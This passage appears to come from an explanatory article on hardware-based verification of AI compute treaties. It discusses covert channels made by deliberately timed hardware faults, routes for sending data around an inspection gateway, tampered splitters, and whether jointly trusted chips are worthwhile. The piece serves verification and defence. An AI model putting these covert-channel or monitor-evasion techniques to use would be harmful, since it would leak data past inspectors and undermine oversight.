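Either side could also cause a fault on purpose to send a message. The inspector's computers in the analysis room work on the host's secret data but may report only an agreed result. An altered computer could break down whenever the data had a certain property, and the inspector would learn one bit from the fault. At ten faults a day, stealing a one-terabyte AI model this way would take about two billion years, but a single bit could reveal whether the host is working on a particular military project.

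A fault can convey more than one bit if the inspector can see when it happened. For instance, choosing which of 1,000 checks to disrupt conveys about 10 bits. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a number of faults above which they are treated as suspicious. Reporting all results together at a fixed time, without saying which check failed, would also help.

The host can use the same trick to send data out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues use failure rates from the training of Meta's Llama 3 model to estimate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If each one interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where the answer stops can carry about 13 bits. That is roughly 1,200 bits a day, far too little to move a model but enough for a password or the answer to a short question. The warden could disrupt the messages by adding fake failures of its own.

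### Why the equipment still needs guards

The splitters only show what passes through the fibres. A host could run another cable around the gateway, or send data by radio, through the power lines or even by varying the heat the building gives off. Cankaya and colleagues' whole design depends on their assumption that somebody else prevents this. The host owns the building and installed the computers, so it has had plenty of opportunity to prepare a hidden route.

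Someone left alone with the gateway could also replace a splitter with a device that looks the same but contains a chip. Cankaya doubts that seals or other tamper-evident features will reliably stop a highly capable state in the near future, and so assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards. The guards should come from different backgrounds so that they watch one another. Cankaya also recommends radio jamming and filters on the power lines.

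The room where the inspector's computers analyse the host's data needs the strictest protection, because even a few bits leaked from it could matter. It might contain only three racks of equipment, so guarding it would be far easier than guarding a whole data centre.

### The dispute over jointly trusted chips

Cankaya's case against shared chips relies partly on the history of nuclear arms control. The paper says researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. It also quotes "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

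The origin of that quotation is uncertain. Yan and Glaser reviewed the same subject, but the conference version of their review does not contain the sentence. There they make the milder point that it is inherently hard for both parties to trust that a barrier contains no hidden trapdoors or leaks. The claim doesn't depend on the quotation, since Kowitt and colleagues made much the same judgement about digital chips in 2026.

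But neither strategy requires proof. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so cheating doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose 50 times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance of just over 2% would be enough to deter it. By that standard, a shared chip could be useful even if the parties could never prove it clean. However, the chance of detection is hard to estimate because a state can rehearse its attack on a replica.

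The work of Ilhan and colleagues is still needed with separate chips, because each side needs computers that it can trust and few states can manufacture advanced chips. A state that buys them abroad has to worry about the manufacturer as well as its treaty partner, so it would benefit from better checks on factories. Cankaya and his co-authors accept that transparent designs and supply chains would add a useful layer of defence to their gateway.

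Separate chips are the more realistic choice for an agreement that has to start within a year or two. A shared chip is worth developing for later, especially for places where the two sides can't install and guard separate equipment.

### Which of the three design rules survive

Neither strategy can follow all three rules for simple inspection devices:

| Rule | One shared chip | Separate chips for each side |
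|---|---|---|
| Few parts | Partly. The chip can have a single job, but it will have too many transistors to check by eye | Only for the optical parts that both sides must trust. The total amount of equipment grows |
| Public design | Yes. It matters even more, because both sides depend on the same circuit | Yes for the method of calculation. Each side can keep its own hardware private |
| Anonymous purchase | No. The factory knows what the chip is for, though the parties can still select copies at random | Yes for optical parts and ordinary FPGAs, but rarely for AI chips |

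The gateway's specification has to be public, or at least known to both sides, because the host cannot reproduce a hash without knowing which packets went into it. The two sides should implement the specification with hardware and software that differ as much as possible, so that one flaw cannot give both the same wrong answer.

Buying parts anonymously was practical for some nuclear equipment. According to Yan and Glaser, the builders of the NG-AMS warhead system used blind purchases and random selection for its commercial hardware and software. Anonymous buying is much harder for advanced AI chips, because the few makers know their large customers and export controls give sellers a reason to ask who the final user will be.

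A room with three racks needs far fewer chips than a data centre, so the inspector might be able to buy a few servers at a time from ordinary resellers. The inspector could also pick chips at random from the host's own data centre, but the host has already had those in its possession.

Buying AI chips anonymously would not protect the inspector against a flaw in every copy, which is a serious danger when so few manufacturers make them. Buying from two companies may not help either if the same factory makes both of their chips. The inspector should therefore care more about getting chips with independent origins than about hiding the purchase. One set of checking computers could use chips designed and made in the United States or Taiwan, and another could use chips designed and made in China. It matters little if one set is slower, because it only has to rerun a small sample of the work.
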